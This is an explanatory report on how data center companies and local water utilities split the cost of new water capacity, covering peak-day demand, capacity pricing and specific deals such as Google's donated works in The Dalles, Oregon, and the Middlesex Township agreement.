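# Who pays for water: infrastructure deals between data center operators and local utilities

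## Why do data centers strain water utilities, and how do utilities pay for expansion?

Data centers house computers that run day and night. Almost all the electricity these computers use turns into heat, which many operators remove by evaporating water. Municipal systems supply 97 percent of the water that data centers use, according to *Water & Data Centers* (2026), a paper from the Water Foundation, a US philanthropy. When a data center needs more than the local utility can deliver, somebody has to pay for new wells, treatment plants, pipes and sewers. Technology companies increasingly do so under contracts with cities and water authorities. Those contracts can also settle who owns the new infrastructure and who is responsible for the debt if the company's plans change.

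Data centers strain water utilities because their demand falls on a limited number of communities and peaks on the hottest days of the year, and utilities have to build enough capacity for those days. The volumes look small nationally. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) projects that data centers will take 0.6 to 1.1 percent of the US public water supply in 2030 if they still use as much water per unit of computing as they did in 2024.

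### How cooling uses water

*Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) describes three loops that remove heat from a large data center. In the first, air or liquid carries heat away from the racks of computers. The second, which usually contains chilled water, picks up that heat indoors, and the third releases it outside. The chilled-water loop is closed, as is the first loop when it uses liquid, so operators fill each once and the same fluid keeps circulating, apart from an occasional flush. Masanet estimates that filling the chilled-water loop of a data center with 100 megawatts (MW) of computing takes only about as much water as three to eight American homes use indoors in a year.

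Most of the water goes to the outdoor loop. In an open cooling tower, warm water falls through a stream of outside air. Some of it evaporates, carrying away heat, and the rest returns to the building cooler. Evaporation leaves minerals behind, so operators regularly drain some of the concentrated water (called blowdown) and add fresh water to replace both losses.

Han and colleagues use "withdrawal" to mean the water a data center takes in. Consumption is the part that evaporates, and discharge is the rest, most of which goes to the city sewer. Masanet defines "withdrawal" more strictly as the water taken from the river or aquifer, which is a larger amount because pipes leak on the way to the data center.

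Withdrawal and discharge affect a utility's costs because they determine how large its water and sewage plants must be. Consumption determines how much water is left for users downstream. Han and colleagues find that data centers consume 70 to 90 percent of the water they withdraw, compared with 5 to 15 percent for city homes. Data centers can still need a lot of sewage capacity. Lebanon, Indiana, has allocated a Meta campus 8 million gallons per day (MGD) of water and 4 MGD of wastewater capacity.

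### Why the hottest day sets the cost

Engineers size treatment plants, pumps and mains for the day of highest demand, with a margin for fires and drought. Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* that water stored in a reservoir does not increase how much a treatment plant can clean in a day. Tanks on the data center's land help during the hottest hours, but a tank of ordinary size would run out during a heatwave of several weeks.

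The peaking factor measures the problem by dividing a customer's highest daily use by its average daily use. A data center that averages 1 MGD with a peaking factor of 4.5 needs 4.5 MGD of capacity, while a factory with the same average and a factor of 1.5 needs 1.5 MGD. At $10–40 million per MGD, the range that Han and colleagues use, capacity for the data center would cost $45–180 million and capacity for the factory $15–60 million. Because both buy 365 million gallons a year, a utility that charged them only by the gallon would collect the same amount from each.

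Ordinary customers together have peaking factors of about 1.5 to 2.5, and data centers with conventional cooling towers are similar, at roughly 2.0 to 2.5. The high factors come from a newer design, the dry cooler with evaporative assistance, which works like a car radiator for most of the year and sprays water only in hot weather, typically for 5 to 15 percent of the year. At one such site in Iowa, Han and colleagues found from the water utility's monthly reports that use in the peak month was 4.3 times the average. They multiplied this by 1.5, a minimum in California's regulations for estimating a month's peak-day use from its average, to get about 6.5. Data centers in the Prince William Water service area in Virginia had a measured combined factor of 10 in 2024. A Microsoft campus in Wisconsin requested 0.7 MGD against an expected average of 23,000 gallons a day, a factor of 30. The Microsoft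 figure isn't comparable to the metered ones because it comes from a plan, and companies request more water than they expect to use.

For the utility, though, the volume a data center requests matters more than the volume it uses. A capacity reservation is the utility's promise to keep a stated daily volume available to one customer, and it takes up system capacity whether or not the customer uses the water. California regulators can stop a utility from adding connections once its commitments equal its capacity, even if actual use is well below that. A campus that needs no cooling water for eleven months of the year can therefore still keep a housing development from being connected.

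### Water, electricity and the closed loop

Some operators avoid this strain on water utilities by cooling with air alone, but that takes more electricity. By the companies' figures, evaporative systems use 10 to 35 percent less power than air-cooled ones in peak summer conditions, when the grid is under the most stress. Han and colleagues roughly estimate that, for 100 MW of computing, evaporative cooling would cut peak power demand by about 30 MW. Generators of that size cost $37 million to $71 million depending on the region, before any long-distance transmission lines, while the water capacity that would replace them costs $12.5 million to $62.5 million. The ranges overlap and the comparison leaves out permits and delays, but it helps explain why a company might be willing to pay for a city's water infrastructure.

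Companies often describe their new sites as closed-loop, which usually refers to the liquid that circulates past the chips, not to how heat leaves the building. Residents may take the term to mean that the sites need hardly any water, but Masanet warns that even closed outdoor systems can evaporate water, since some spray it on the outside of the pipes or into the incoming air.

Meta's campus in Lebanon is the clearest case. The company describes it as a closed-loop, liquid-cooled system that will use no water for most of the year, yet it has secured 8 MGD for peak days. The contract lists an average of 4 MGD, which implies a peaking factor of only 2.0. Han and colleagues doubt that average. They applied the water intensity of Meta's existing US sites to a one-gigawatt campus and got an average of at most 1.27 MGD, which implies a peaking factor of at least 6.3. They regard the contract's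 average as a placeholder that keeps the company's options open. This is an inference from other sites, and it can't be confirmed yet because the campus has not run at full capacity.

Newer AI hardware may ease the trade-off. Masanet notes that if the cooling liquid can enter the racks at 45°C, a dry cooler works until the outside air reaches about 40°C, a temperature most places seldom exceed. Han and colleagues counter that a fifth or more of the heat in liquid-cooled racks still leaves by air, which has to be cooler than the liquid, and that operators still use evaporation at the peak. Both can be right, because annual use can fall much more than peak use. On Han and colleagues' assumptions, 100 MW of computing on cooling towers uses about 1 MGD on average and needs 2.5 MGD of capacity. With dry coolers and a summer spray, average use falls by seven-eighths, to around 0.13 MGD, but a prudent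 planner would still reserve about 1 MGD of capacity, only 60 percent less. For the most heat-tolerant servers, they halve that reservation to 0.5 MGD. A company would have little reason to pay for 8 MGD if it were certain that its campus could get through the hottest day without water.

### How much new capacity, and at what price

Few researchers have tried to estimate data centers' peak water demand for the whole country. Masanet reviewed 31 studies of data center water use and found one that quantified the capacity needed. Han and colleagues started with the 2024 sustainability reports of five hyperscale operators, which run data centers for their own services, and seven colocation providers, which rent out space and cooling. The hyperscale operators consumed an average of 0.55 liters of water per kilowatt-hour of computing, and the colocation providers 0.65. The team then applied three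 growth cases based on projections from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, in which the electricity use of US data centers grows by 13 percent a year, 27 percent, or a rate in between. They converted consumption into withdrawal, calculated a daily average, and multiplied it by an assumed peaking factor of 4.5.

In the low case, average demand reaches 223 MGD in 2030. Multiplying that by 4.5 gives 1,003 MGD of capacity, which is 697 MGD more than the 306 MGD that the same method gives for 2024. The high case comes to 1,451 MGD. New York City delivers about 1,000 MGD on an average day. The estimated cost of new capacity, $10–40 million per MGD, is based on 17 water and sewer projects, six of them connected with data centers.

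| Water use per unit of computing, 2024–2030 | New capacity, low to high growth | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at the 2024 level | 697–1,451 MGD | $7–58 billion |
| Falls 5 percent a year | 431–972 MGD | $4–39 billion |
| Falls 10 percent a year | 227–604 MGD | $2–24 billion |

The peaking factor is the least certain part of this estimate. It rests largely on Northern Virginia, where a regional study put the combined factor of hundreds of data centers at 3.5 to 3.7. Han and colleagues added a quarter for reserves and held the factor at 4.5 through 2030 in every row of the table. A constant factor is hard to reconcile with falling water use, because a main way to cut annual use is to switch to dry coolers that spray water in summer, and those have the highest peaking factors. A 10 percent annual cut leaves water use per unit of computing at 53 percent of its 2024 level after six years, but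 a rise in the peaking factor to 8.5 over the same period would cancel the whole saving in capacity. Han and colleagues think the true factor is probably above 4.5, so the bottom row may well be too low.

Water intensity is uncertain too. The five hyperscale operators account for about 86 percent of hyperscale computing load, but the seven colocation providers account for only 22 percent of colocation load, and Han and colleagues had to guess the American share of several companies' global totals. Published assumptions about the US average in 2030 range from 0.22 to 2.5 liters per kilowatt-hour, according to Masanet. To check the scale of their results, Han and colleagues ran their model with one of the higher sets of assumptions, published by Tianqi Xiao and colleagues in 2025, and got 1,767 to 3,730 MGD. Unit costs vary just as widely. The 17 projects range from $6 million per MGD for a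 wastewater recycling plant to $86 million per MGD for a project with advanced treatment of both water and sewage, and some of the totals exclude pipelines.

The "value" is also not a forecast of anyone's bill, since some of the capacity already exists, though how much is guesswork. Han and colleagues take their figures for spare treatment capacity from a survey that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) carried out in 2006 and has not updated. The average surplus was 0.84 MGD in systems serving 10,001 to 50,000 people and 9.41 MGD in those serving more than half a million. Han and colleagues argue that little has changed, because utilities expand in step with population and their funding needs have grown. That is plausible, but a utility whose customers have since installed water-saving fixtures could have more spare capacity than the survey indicates. The totals in the table do not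 use the survey figures, but those figures help in estimating how much of the total capacity utilities would have to build. Based on the 2006 figures, many towns could not supply even one large campus with their spare capacity.

### Where a utility's money comes from

Willson (2026) notes in *Thirsty data centers fuel local angst over water infrastructure* that most American water utilities are small not-for-profits, whereas investor-owned companies dominate electricity. A municipal utility is a city department or public authority with no shareholders to absorb a loss. A council or board sets its rates, in most states without review by an outside commission. An investor-owned utility raises capital from shareholders, and a state commission sets rates that allow them a return. The California Water Association's *What You Need to Know About Data Centers & Water* gives the position of utilities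 regulated this way, which is that developers should bear the full cost of the infrastructure and capacity they require and of any stranded investment.

Customers' regular bills are the main source of money for both kinds. Columbus, Ohio, which has at least 130 data centers in its metropolitan area, is raising water rates by 18 percent and sewer rates by 8 percent in 2026. Residents blame the data centers. The head of the water department told Willson that they still use only a small share of the supply, and the city is also planning for drought, a growing population and a semiconductor plant, so nobody can yet say how much of the increase is theirs. The utility is studying whether large users pay their share. (How utilities divide running costs among customers is a separate problem.)

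New customers also pay a connection charge, a one-time fee for a share of the system's capacity. If the utility sets the fee by average use, a customer with a high peaking factor pays little for the peak capacity it needs.

Rates and fees seldom cover a new treatment plant up front, so utilities borrow. They sell bonds and repay them over decades, mostly from rates. They can also borrow from state revolving funds, which make low-interest loans with federal support. Indiana's fund is financing the $560 million project that will bring 25 MGD to the district around Meta's Lebanon campus. California, by contrast, generally limits such loans to expansions of about 10 percent above a system's existing peak-day demand, so a town that peaks at 10 MGD could finance roughly 1 MGD this way. Extra federal money for these funds from the 2021 infrastructure law was due to run out at the end of September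 2026.

The remaining source of money is the company itself. Data centers usually pay for the lines that connect them to the existing network, as any customer would. Assigning the cost of a new reservoir or treatment plant is harder because other people will use it too. Some state laws require a large user to pay its pro rata share, meaning a share of the cost equal to its share of the capacity. In other cases, the company pays for the works outright or builds them, then donates them to the utility. Han and colleagues would go further by having companies add as much capacity as they take, and they propose a score based on this idea.

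The need to expand quickly favors using the data center company's money. A new water source can take 20 years to find and bring into service, and the American Water Works Association (AWWA), the utilities' trade body, writes in *Helping utilities navigate data center growth* (2025) that data centers require faster planning than other industrial customers. AWWA advises utilities to settle peak demand, cooling method and expansion plans with the developer well before construction, according to WaterWorld's *Water utilities urged to plan early*. If the company donates a plant, the utility avoids the debt but still has to pay for upkeep. Shaolei Ren, one of Han's co-authors, told Willson that water infrastructure lasts 50 or 60 years, while a data center's design life is 15 or 20.

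## What forms do the deals take, and how large are they?

That difference in lifespans matters more to a town that borrowed to pay for the infrastructure, because the town may still be repaying the loan when the data center closes. Most deals on public record take one of six forms, and large projects often combine several.

| Form | Who builds | Who owns | Who borrows | Who operates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
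| Company builds and donates | Company | Utility, after the transfer | No public borrowing | Utility |
| Company pays the utility to build | Utility | Utility | No public borrowing if the company pays up front | Utility |
| Company pays for a dedicated recycling plant | Company or utility | Usually the utility | Depends on the contract | Utility or a contractor |
| Public borrows and recovers the money through charges | Utility | Utility | Utility, often from a state fund | Utility |
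| Utility invests alongside the developer | Utility | Utility or the project's investors | Utility or the project's investors | Utility |
| Company makes a voluntary grant | Utility | Utility | No public borrowing | Utility |

### When the company pays

A company that builds the water infrastructure itself controls the schedule and normally bears any cost overruns. Google's deal with The Dalles, Oregon, is the best-known example. The utility has to run the infrastructure once the company hands it over, so it needs a say in the design. When the utility builds with the company's money, it chooses the design and the contractor, but the contract has to specify who pays if bids exceed the estimate.

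Even a modest request can lead to a large bill. Han and colleagues describe a town in Wisconsin, apparently Port Washington, where a data center developer asked for 1.2 MGD. That would have taken most of the town's spare capacity, which was less than 2 MGD in 2024, and the upgrades are costing the developer over $100 million. This is more than $83 million per MGD requested, about twice the top of the $10–40 million range that Han and colleagues use for new capacity. Either the works are unusually expensive or they add more than 1.2 MGD, in which case the town gains capacity to sell to others. The developer reportedly wanted the water for cooling at first and later for fire suppression, but the utility has to reserve the capacity either way.

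A company can also pay for a plant that recycles water for data centers, like the one that serves Microsoft in Quincy, Washington. Recycling leaves more drinking water for everyone else, but the plant may have few other customers if the data center closes.

### Buying into an existing system

Some deals need no new treatment plant. In Middlesex Township, Pennsylvania, Carlisle Development Partners plans an 18-building campus and asked the township's municipal authority for up to 400,000 gallons of water a day. The authority calculated that it had 910,000 gallons a day to spare at peak demand, according to Government Technology's *Pennsylvania Community Works to Accommodate Data Center Water Needs*, a reprint of a 2025 PennLive report. Its board informally agreed to the request, which would cap the campus's daily use. The developer pays connection charges and the cost of extending water lines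 to the site, and the authority operates the system. Peter Lusardi, the authority's chairman, expected the charges to help cover its capital costs for several years.

In February 2026 PennLive reported that the developer had signed a $14.1 million agreement for access to the water and sewer systems. Common Dreams' *Data Center Giant Secures $14 Million Deal* repeats the figure without a breakdown. The authority treats 400,000 gallons a day as equal to 2,367 homes. Dividing $14.1 million by 2,367 gives just under $6,000 per home, a plausible charge for connecting one house to both water and sewer. The developer therefore seems to be paying an ordinary connection charge for each of those 2,367 homes, and the authority can spend the money on the whole system. Phil Neiderer, a township supervisor, similarly described it as money for planned projects unrelated to the data center.

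The allocation is small for a campus of this size, and residents of Middlesex Township asked how 400,000 gallons a day could be enough. Pennsylvania DEP, the state's environmental regulator, lists a $15 billion project in the same county with the same allocation and an energy demand of 1.35 gigawatts. It is almost certainly this campus. Meta's campus in Lebanon, Indiana, is smaller, at one gigawatt, but has secured 20 times as much water.

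To meet peak demand, the developer plans to store water in tanks of about 2 million gallons each, which would fill in cooler weather and supply the cooling system when the temperature rises above roughly 85°F. In Middlesex Township Planning Commission's *Workshop Meeting Minutes* (2026), one commissioner estimates the total storage at about 40 million gallons. If that is right, the tanks would hold 100 days of the campus's full allocation, enough for a long heatwave. The developer would pay for its own peak capacity on its own land, and the authority would have to reserve only 0.4 MGD. Few of the deals on record address peak demand so directly.

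The protection lasts only as long as the cap, and the developer has written that the allocation can be "revisited and adjusted" once the authority's second well is available. The authority was already developing that well before the data center was proposed. Other users will want that water too. In Middlesex Township's *Supervisor Meeting* (2026), the minutes of a February meeting, Neiderer puts the spare capacity at about 1 million gallons a day, which would leave 600,000 after the data center's share. For comparison, a housing development the township approved earlier was allotted about 250,000.

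Middlesex Township also shows how easily people can confuse the sums in these deals, because three different figures of about $14 million are in circulation:

- **Water and sewer access:** the $14.1 million that PennLive reported.
- **A construction guarantee:** under Middlesex Township's *Developer's Agreement* (2026), the developer must post $14,153,608.50 as security for roads, stormwater systems and other site works. The township can draw on it if the developer fails to finish the work, but otherwise has to release it.
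- **A community payment:** under Middlesex Township's *Community Benefits Agreement* (2026), the developer would contribute $14 million for land preservation, public safety, parks and tax relief. None of those purposes is water.

The first two figures are close enough that they may be the same. The security agreement dates from September, seven months after PennLive's report, but an engineer had estimated the cost of some of the site works in early February. The per-home arithmetic suggests a separate connection charge but doesn't prove there was one.

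### When the public pays first

The city of DeKalb, Illinois, is itself paying for a new water main. The city council budgeted about $5.33 million for 3.8 miles of 16-inch pipe, according to Hoodline's *DeKalb Signs Off on $5.3 Million Water Lifeline for 560‑Acre Data Center* (2026). The main will serve a campus planned by the data center company Edged, as well as other industry the city hopes to attract to its south side. Edged describes its cooling as waterless, but the campus still needs municipal water for daily use and fire protection.

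The city chose to use its water fund's reserve instead of taking a low-interest state loan. This avoids interest but leaves less money for repairs elsewhere in the system. Officials say the fund will remain in good shape, and they expect the investment to pay off through jobs and property taxes. But property taxes do not automatically go into a water fund, so water customers could end up paying for a main whose benefits go mostly to taxpayers. The two groups are largely the same people, though a household that uses a lot of water and owns little property would do worse than its neighbors. Hoodline reports no contribution from Edged toward the cost.

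A water fund can manage $5.33 million, but larger projects usually require borrowing. The water and wastewater projects for the district around Meta's campus in Lebanon will cost more than $1 billion, and the state is financing part of that. Besides the $560 million for new water supply, Han and colleagues list $350 million to expand wastewater treatment and $225 million to upgrade existing infrastructure. If the expected customers don't come, other customers may have to repay more of the debt.

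### When a utility becomes an investor

In Greene County, Pennsylvania, the utility is investing in the data center project itself. Essential Utilities, an investor-owned water and gas company, announced in August 2025 that it would invest $26 million in a 1,400-acre site that International Electric Power is developing. Essential's water subsidiary, Aqua, plans to design, build and operate an 18-million-gallon-per-day treatment plant that would draw on the Monongahela River.

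The $26 million is a stake in the data center project, and Essential gave no cost for the plant. At $10–40 million per MGD, 18 MGD of capacity would cost $180–720 million. A plant that treats river water for industrial use may be cheaper than one that supplies drinking water, but even at $6 million per MGD, the lowest cost in Han and colleagues' sample, it would cost $108 million. The announcement does not specify who would own the plant or who would pay the rest of its cost.

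The 18 MGD would supply both computer cooling and a 944 MW gas-fired power station on the site, and Essential did not say how much each would use. Most other data centers buy electricity from the grid, so their deals with the local utility do not include the water used to generate it.

This form gives the utility a reason to want the data center to succeed, since it would earn money both as an investor and as a water supplier. If the project fails, it could lose money in both roles. Shareholders would bear the loss on the $26 million. Aqua's other customers might bear some of the loss on the plant, depending on how Aqua finances it and whether state regulators let Aqua recover the cost through general rates. When Essential made its announcement, International Electric Power was still looking for investors for the next stage, and Essential warned its shareholders that the outcome depended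 on whether the data center got permits, was built and found a tenant.

### How the deals compare

| Place | Company | Sum | Capacity | Owner and operator | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middlesex Township, Pennsylvania | Carlisle Development Partners | $14.1 million for water and sewer access; breakdown undisclosed | Up to 0.4 MGD | Public system; municipal authority operates | Signed, according to PennLive |
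| Port Washington, Wisconsin (apparent location) | Data center developer | Over $100 million | 1.2 MGD requested; capacity added not stated | Not stated | Upgrades reported; contract terms not stated |
| Greene County, Pennsylvania | Essential Utilities and International Electric Power | $26 million stake in the project; plant cost undisclosed | 18 MGD, shared with a power station | Owner undisclosed; Aqua would operate | Investment agreement announced; plant planned |
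| DeKalb, Illinois | Edged | About $5.33 million, from the city | 16-inch main; daily capacity not stated | City | Council approved the budget and contractor |
| Lebanon, Indiana | Meta | Over $1 billion for the whole district, partly state-financed | 25 MGD of water and 15 MGD of wastewater treatment; 8 MGD of the water for Meta | Public utilities | Contract signed; Meta's full supply due in 2031 |
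| Louisiana | A large technology company | Up to $400 million | Not stated | Public water systems | Company commitment |

The sums run from about $5 million to more than $1 billion, but they pay for different things. DeKalb is buying a pipe, at about $1.4 million a mile, and no treatment capacity. The Lebanon, Indiana, project includes new supply at roughly $22 million per MGD and wastewater treatment at $23 million per MGD, so adding 1 MGD of each costs about $46 million. If the $14.1 million in Middlesex Township is a connection charge, it comes to $35 million per MGD for water and sewer together. That is somewhat less than Lebanon's cost for new capacity, which is reasonable for a share of an existing system. But selling that share means the township will need new capacity sooner, and nobody has published an estimate of the cost.

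The sums are also small next to the cost of the data centers. The Middlesex Township payment is less than 0.1% of the project's $15 billion cost. A developer worried about delay has good reason to pay without much argument, and a township that knows this has more bargaining power than its budget would suggest.

The promises also differ in strength. The Louisiana figure is a ceiling, so the company could spend much less than $400 million and still meet its commitment. Capacity can be conditional too. In Botetourt County, Virginia, a data center would start with 2 MGD and could expand to 8 MGD only after the water authority finds new sources.

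Even a contract with a fixed total may not produce the whole sum. The Middlesex Township community payment is split into six equal installments, two for each of three campuses. One is due when construction starts on a campus and the other when its first building opens. If the developer never builds the third campus, it will not owe a third of the money. While legal challenges to the project continue, the installments go into an escrow account that the township cannot draw on. WHP 580's *Middlesex Township Approves Major Data Center Project* (2026) reported that the township's supervisors approved the project, including this agreement, by two votes to none.

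### Grants and company totals

The community payment in Middlesex Township is part of a wider pattern of companies offering money to the places that host them. *Want an Animal Shelter?* (Hoplamazian, 2026) describes a $10 million donation from OpenAI, Oracle and other companies for a recreation center in Saline, Michigan, and $15 million from Compass Datacenters for an animal shelter in Ellis County, Texas. Such gifts may win support for a project, but they don't improve the water system, so a town that compares offers by total value could accept a generous one and still have to pay for a new well.

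Some grants do go to water utilities. Google is funding leak detection in Omaha, Nebraska, and water reuse at a treatment plant in Fort Wayne, Indiana. Repairing leaks is among the more useful things a company can fund, because the utility has to treat and pump the lost water too. On the hottest days, the water saved also frees plant capacity for other customers.

Google says it has committed more than $500 million to date to water, wastewater and reuse infrastructure and to the utilities that serve its sites. It does not break the figure down by place or year, say how much it has spent, or separate gifts from costs that any large customer would have to cover, such as the pipes to its own site. The total could therefore count $50 million for a plant that only a Google data center needs in the same way as $50 million for a town's old mains, though only the spending on the mains would be a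 contribution beyond the company's own costs.

Google also says it has announced over $100 million in 2026 for community water sources, infrastructure and access in 14 states, but does not say whether this is part of the $500 million. It lists 18 initiatives and names a water utility as the recipient only for those in Omaha and Fort Wayne. One entry, for Texas, is too general to classify. Most of the others pay for habitat, farmland or stormwater projects, including new culverts for Apache trout in Arizona and wetlands in Georgia. Some of these projects put water back into rivers and aquifers, which Google counts toward its goal of replenishing more water than it consumes by 2030. But restoring a wetland does not add treatment capacity, so it does little for a utility that runs short of capacity on the hottest day of the year.

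## What happens when the company builds the system and gives it to the city?

Google's deal with The Dalles, Oregon, adds water capacity. The city has about 16,200 residents, and Google has run data centers there since 2006. In 2021 the company planned two more on the site of a former aluminum smelter. It offered to build wells, tanks, pumps and sewers worth an estimated $28.5 million and give them to the city, which would own and run them. Infrastructure that a company gives to a utility is called donated works. Google finished the job in 2025, so it is now possible to see which costs the company covered and which stayed with the city.

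### What each side promised

The City of The Dalles' *Infrastructure Agreement* (2021) is a contract between the city, Google's subsidiary Design LLC, and a second company, Moraine Industries. The public copy has no date or signatures, so the signed version could differ in its details. The council approved the agreement 5–0 on November 8, 2021, according to the minutes of the City of The Dalles' *Regular City Council Meeting* (2021), and Google has since built the works. The agreement lasts at most 15 years, until about the end of 2036.

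Google's agreement with The Dalles covers nine projects, eight of which the company builds. City staff described these eight in the September agenda packet for the City of The Dalles' *Regular City Council Meeting* (2021). They are a link between two water mains, two wells, a storage reservoir, a booster pump station, a sewage pump station, a sewer main under the railroad and an access corridor for utilities. Google handles land, permits, design and construction, and the city approves the plans. The city is responsible for the ninth project, a program to monitor water levels in the aquifer, which depends on public money being available. Google's obligation is also conditional, since it doesn't have to build anything if it can't get permits for the new data centers.

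The company also transfers groundwater rights of 6.01 cubic feet per second, about 3.88 MGD. Oregon declared The Dalles a critical groundwater area in 1959, after the water table fell sharply, and no new rights to its natural groundwater are available. Google acquired its rights with the smelter site and transferred only some of them. Staff wrote that the transferred rights would cover about two-thirds of the new wells' capacity, but the share is closer to three-quarters, since the two wells can each pump 1,800 gallons a minute, or 5.18 MGD together. The city can cover the other 1.3 MGD with about 5 MGD of unused groundwater rights it already held.

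Some residents asked why Google would give away something so valuable. Dave Anderson, then the city's public works director, answered that the company had no expertise in running a water system. Parks (2021) reported in *Residents seek more transparency from Google in water deal with The Dalles* that Anderson had also told the council a private owner could use the wells as the smelter once did. The contract gives a simpler reason. The city's promise of water depends on the transfer, unless the city is satisfied that it has enough water from elsewhere.

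Once that condition is met, the city must provide enough water and sewer capacity for the old and new data centers "within its reasonable ability to do so," which is weaker than a guarantee. The contract sets no penalty for falling short and no order of priority among customers in a drought, though Anderson told residents that public health and safety would come first. It also doesn't require Google to buy a minimum amount of water. Staff said that both the rights and the wells' capacity exceeded what Google had requested for the new development, which would leave the city with a net gain. Residents couldn't check this at the time, because the contract kept the requested volumes confidential and the city released Google's usage figures only after a lawsuit.

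### How the contract divides later costs

Section 7 lets Google deduct the cost of some of the works from the connection charges on its new data centers. City code allows this for any developer whose works have room to serve others. The credit probably cost the city little. Consultants' slides for the City of The Dalles' *City Council Work Session* (2024) show that its connection charges dated from 2007 and that the charge for the largest water meter was $115,850. Water connection charges brought in only about $75,000 a year from all new customers. Google therefore paid far more to build the works than it would have paid in standard fees. But it would have had to spend some of the $28.5 million anyway, because the city already required developers to build the pipes and pumps they needed.

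Section 8 bars the city from charging Google "capital cost recovery" for the works the company built. If the city had borrowed $28.5 million and built them itself, it would have recovered the money through rates over several decades, and Google, its largest customer, would have paid part of it. Google has already paid the whole amount, so without this clause it would pay for the works twice if the city set rates to recover the value of its entire system, including the donated works. Google still pays the same rates as other commercial and industrial customers for operating costs and for the rest of the system.

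The contract is less clear about who pays to replace the works when they wear out. If a pump fails in 2045, the city could treat its replacement as a new project that Google helps pay for like any other customer. Section 8 supports that reading because it calls for rates that cover the capital costs of operating and improving the system "for all customers." Google could answer that a new pump in a donated pump station is a capital cost of that station, and the contract doesn't define capital costs.

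The 15-year limit reduces the problem, since most of the works should outlast the agreement and the exemption presumably ends with it. But a prudent utility starts saving for replacement long before the works wear out. Replacing $28.5 million of works would cost $570,000 a year before inflation if spread evenly over 50 years, though part of that is for sewers. That isn't trivial for a city that collects about $6.5 million a year in water rates. If Google is exempt from contributing to these savings, other customers have to pay its share until 2036.

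Section 9 covers aquifer storage and recovery, in which the city pumps treated water underground in wet months and withdraws it in dry ones. The city must make a good-faith effort to supply this water at no additional cost to Google. Stored water costs more than water delivered directly because the city has to pump it down and up again. The city can't bill Google separately for the extra expense, even though the stored water may help serve its data centers. Under Section 11, both sides are to consider supplying treated stream water to the new storage well, partly because water with fewer minerals would reduce industrial use. This would also benefit Google, because cooling towers produce less blowdown with such water.

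Section 12 ends Google's responsibility for the works once the city accepts them. The contractor must guarantee materials and workmanship for a year, so the city can pursue the contractor for defects in that period. With that warranty in place, the city has no further recourse against Google for repairs or upgrades to the water and sewer systems related to Google's data centers, including those outside the eight donated projects. The section also releases Google from any water or sewer work it still owed under three earlier agreements, from 2005 and 2008. The city's gain from the deal is therefore $28.5 million minus the value of that work.

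Under section 13, the city alone operates and maintains the whole system. Owners of water systems ordinarily have this responsibility, and the city wanted ownership. But it means that after the $28.5 million, Google's largest cost under the agreement, the city still had the continuing costs of operation and maintenance.

### How the underground storage works

Google handed over the storage system to the city on October 22, 2025. The city gets most of its water from mountain streams, which usually supply enough in winter but run low in summer. Apart from its reservoir, it had nowhere to store the winter surplus. It can now send water from its Wicks treatment plant to the new well near the data centers and inject it into an aquifer. The top of the aquifer is nearly 300 feet down, beneath mostly watertight basalt. In summer the city pumps the water back up. State rules let it recover up to 95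 percent of what it injects, according to Anderson, who corrected the 90 percent figure in the original staff report.

The treatment plant limits how much water the city can store, because it must supply customers before any water is left to inject. To free up capacity, the city plans to run the well that serves the east side of town all winter instead of turning it off as it used to, public works director Dale McCabe told Columbia Gorge News. Jerry Anderson, who manages water distribution, said the city wasn't diverting any extra water from the creeks.

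If both descriptions are exact, the gain for the aquifer is doubtful. The additional water would come from the east-side well, and staff wrote in 2021 that the city's existing wells tap the same aquifer as the new ones. The city would be taking groundwater out in one place to put stream water in at another. But Jerry Anderson may have meant only that the city is staying within its legal limits. In that case, the city could be capturing stream water that it used to let pass, and the aquifer would gain. Monthly figures for the creeks, the treatment plant and each well would show whether it does.

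Google puts the benefit at 100 million gallons a year, but its accounts of that number differ. Townsend (2025) attributes "over 100 million additional gallons" to the storage system and its groundwater rights together in *A new water infrastructure project is increasing water security in Oregon*. At the handover, Anthony Giovannone, who manages utility strategy for Google's data centers, described the amount as "above and beyond" what the new data centers will need. Columbia Gorge News reports that the city will inject about 100 million gallons each year. A later Google slide, *Google's Investment Helps Secure The Dalles' Water Future*, uses the number for the volume of groundwater rights that the company transferred.

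The slide's figure can't be the full amount of the rights, because 3.88 MGD comes to about 1.4 billion gallons a year. Giovannone's version makes more sense. In it, 100 million gallons is what is left for the city after Google's new buildings take their share, which would be about 7 percent of the city's annual use. If it is stored water, it could matter more than that percentage implies, because the city could save it for the driest weeks. Over 100 summer days, 95 million gallons would provide almost 1 MGD. But Google hasn't shown how it calculated the surplus, and the surplus depends on how much water the new data centers use.

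Google's water use is growing quickly. It rose from 104 million gallons in 2012, or 12 percent of the city's water, to 434 million in 2024, about a third, according to two 2026 articles by Ehrlich for Oregon Public Broadcasting (OPB), *As Google's water demands grow* and *The Dalles' mayor called OPB's data center story inaccurate*. The city's population grew by about 12 percent over the same period. In 2025 Google used 550 million gallons, according to Columbia Community Connection's *The Dalles faces a $259 million water rebuild* (2026). That one-year increase of 116 million gallons was larger than the 100 million gallons.

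The storage system is still unproven. The city ran its first full test in the summer of 2025 and planned a 160-day test for the following winter. Columbia Community Connection reports that the running costs won't be clear until the system has operated for several years. Consultants also warned the council of possible water quality problems at another *City Council Work Session* (City of The Dalles, 2024) in August 2024.

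### What the city has to pay for next

The donated works are small compared with the city's own water plan, which would cost about $260 million over 20 years. The largest item, at $88 million, is replacing and expanding the Wicks treatment plant, parts of which are 75 years old. Another $59 million would replace the main pipelines from the plant to the city, which are about 80 years old and may be one reason the system loses 17.5 percent of its water.

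Ehrlich's first article includes a $70 million reservoir expansion in the $260 million, but the city's schedule places most of that spending after the first 20 years. Columbia Community Connection lists $17.5 million for the dam and its spillway within the 20 years and $59.7 million afterward, and the consultants' slides also put construction of the new dam between years 20 and 50. Including spending after the first 20 years, the city's total is about $410 million.

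In the consultants' financing model, borrowing would pay for 77 percent of the 20-year plan, mostly through two 35-year federal loans. The consultants assumed an interest rate of 3.5 percent, although the rate at the time was 4.15 percent. Cash would cover the other 23 percent, including money from water rates, connection charges and some of what Google pays the city and county under an agreement that discounts its property taxes. Customers will repay most of the loans through their bills.

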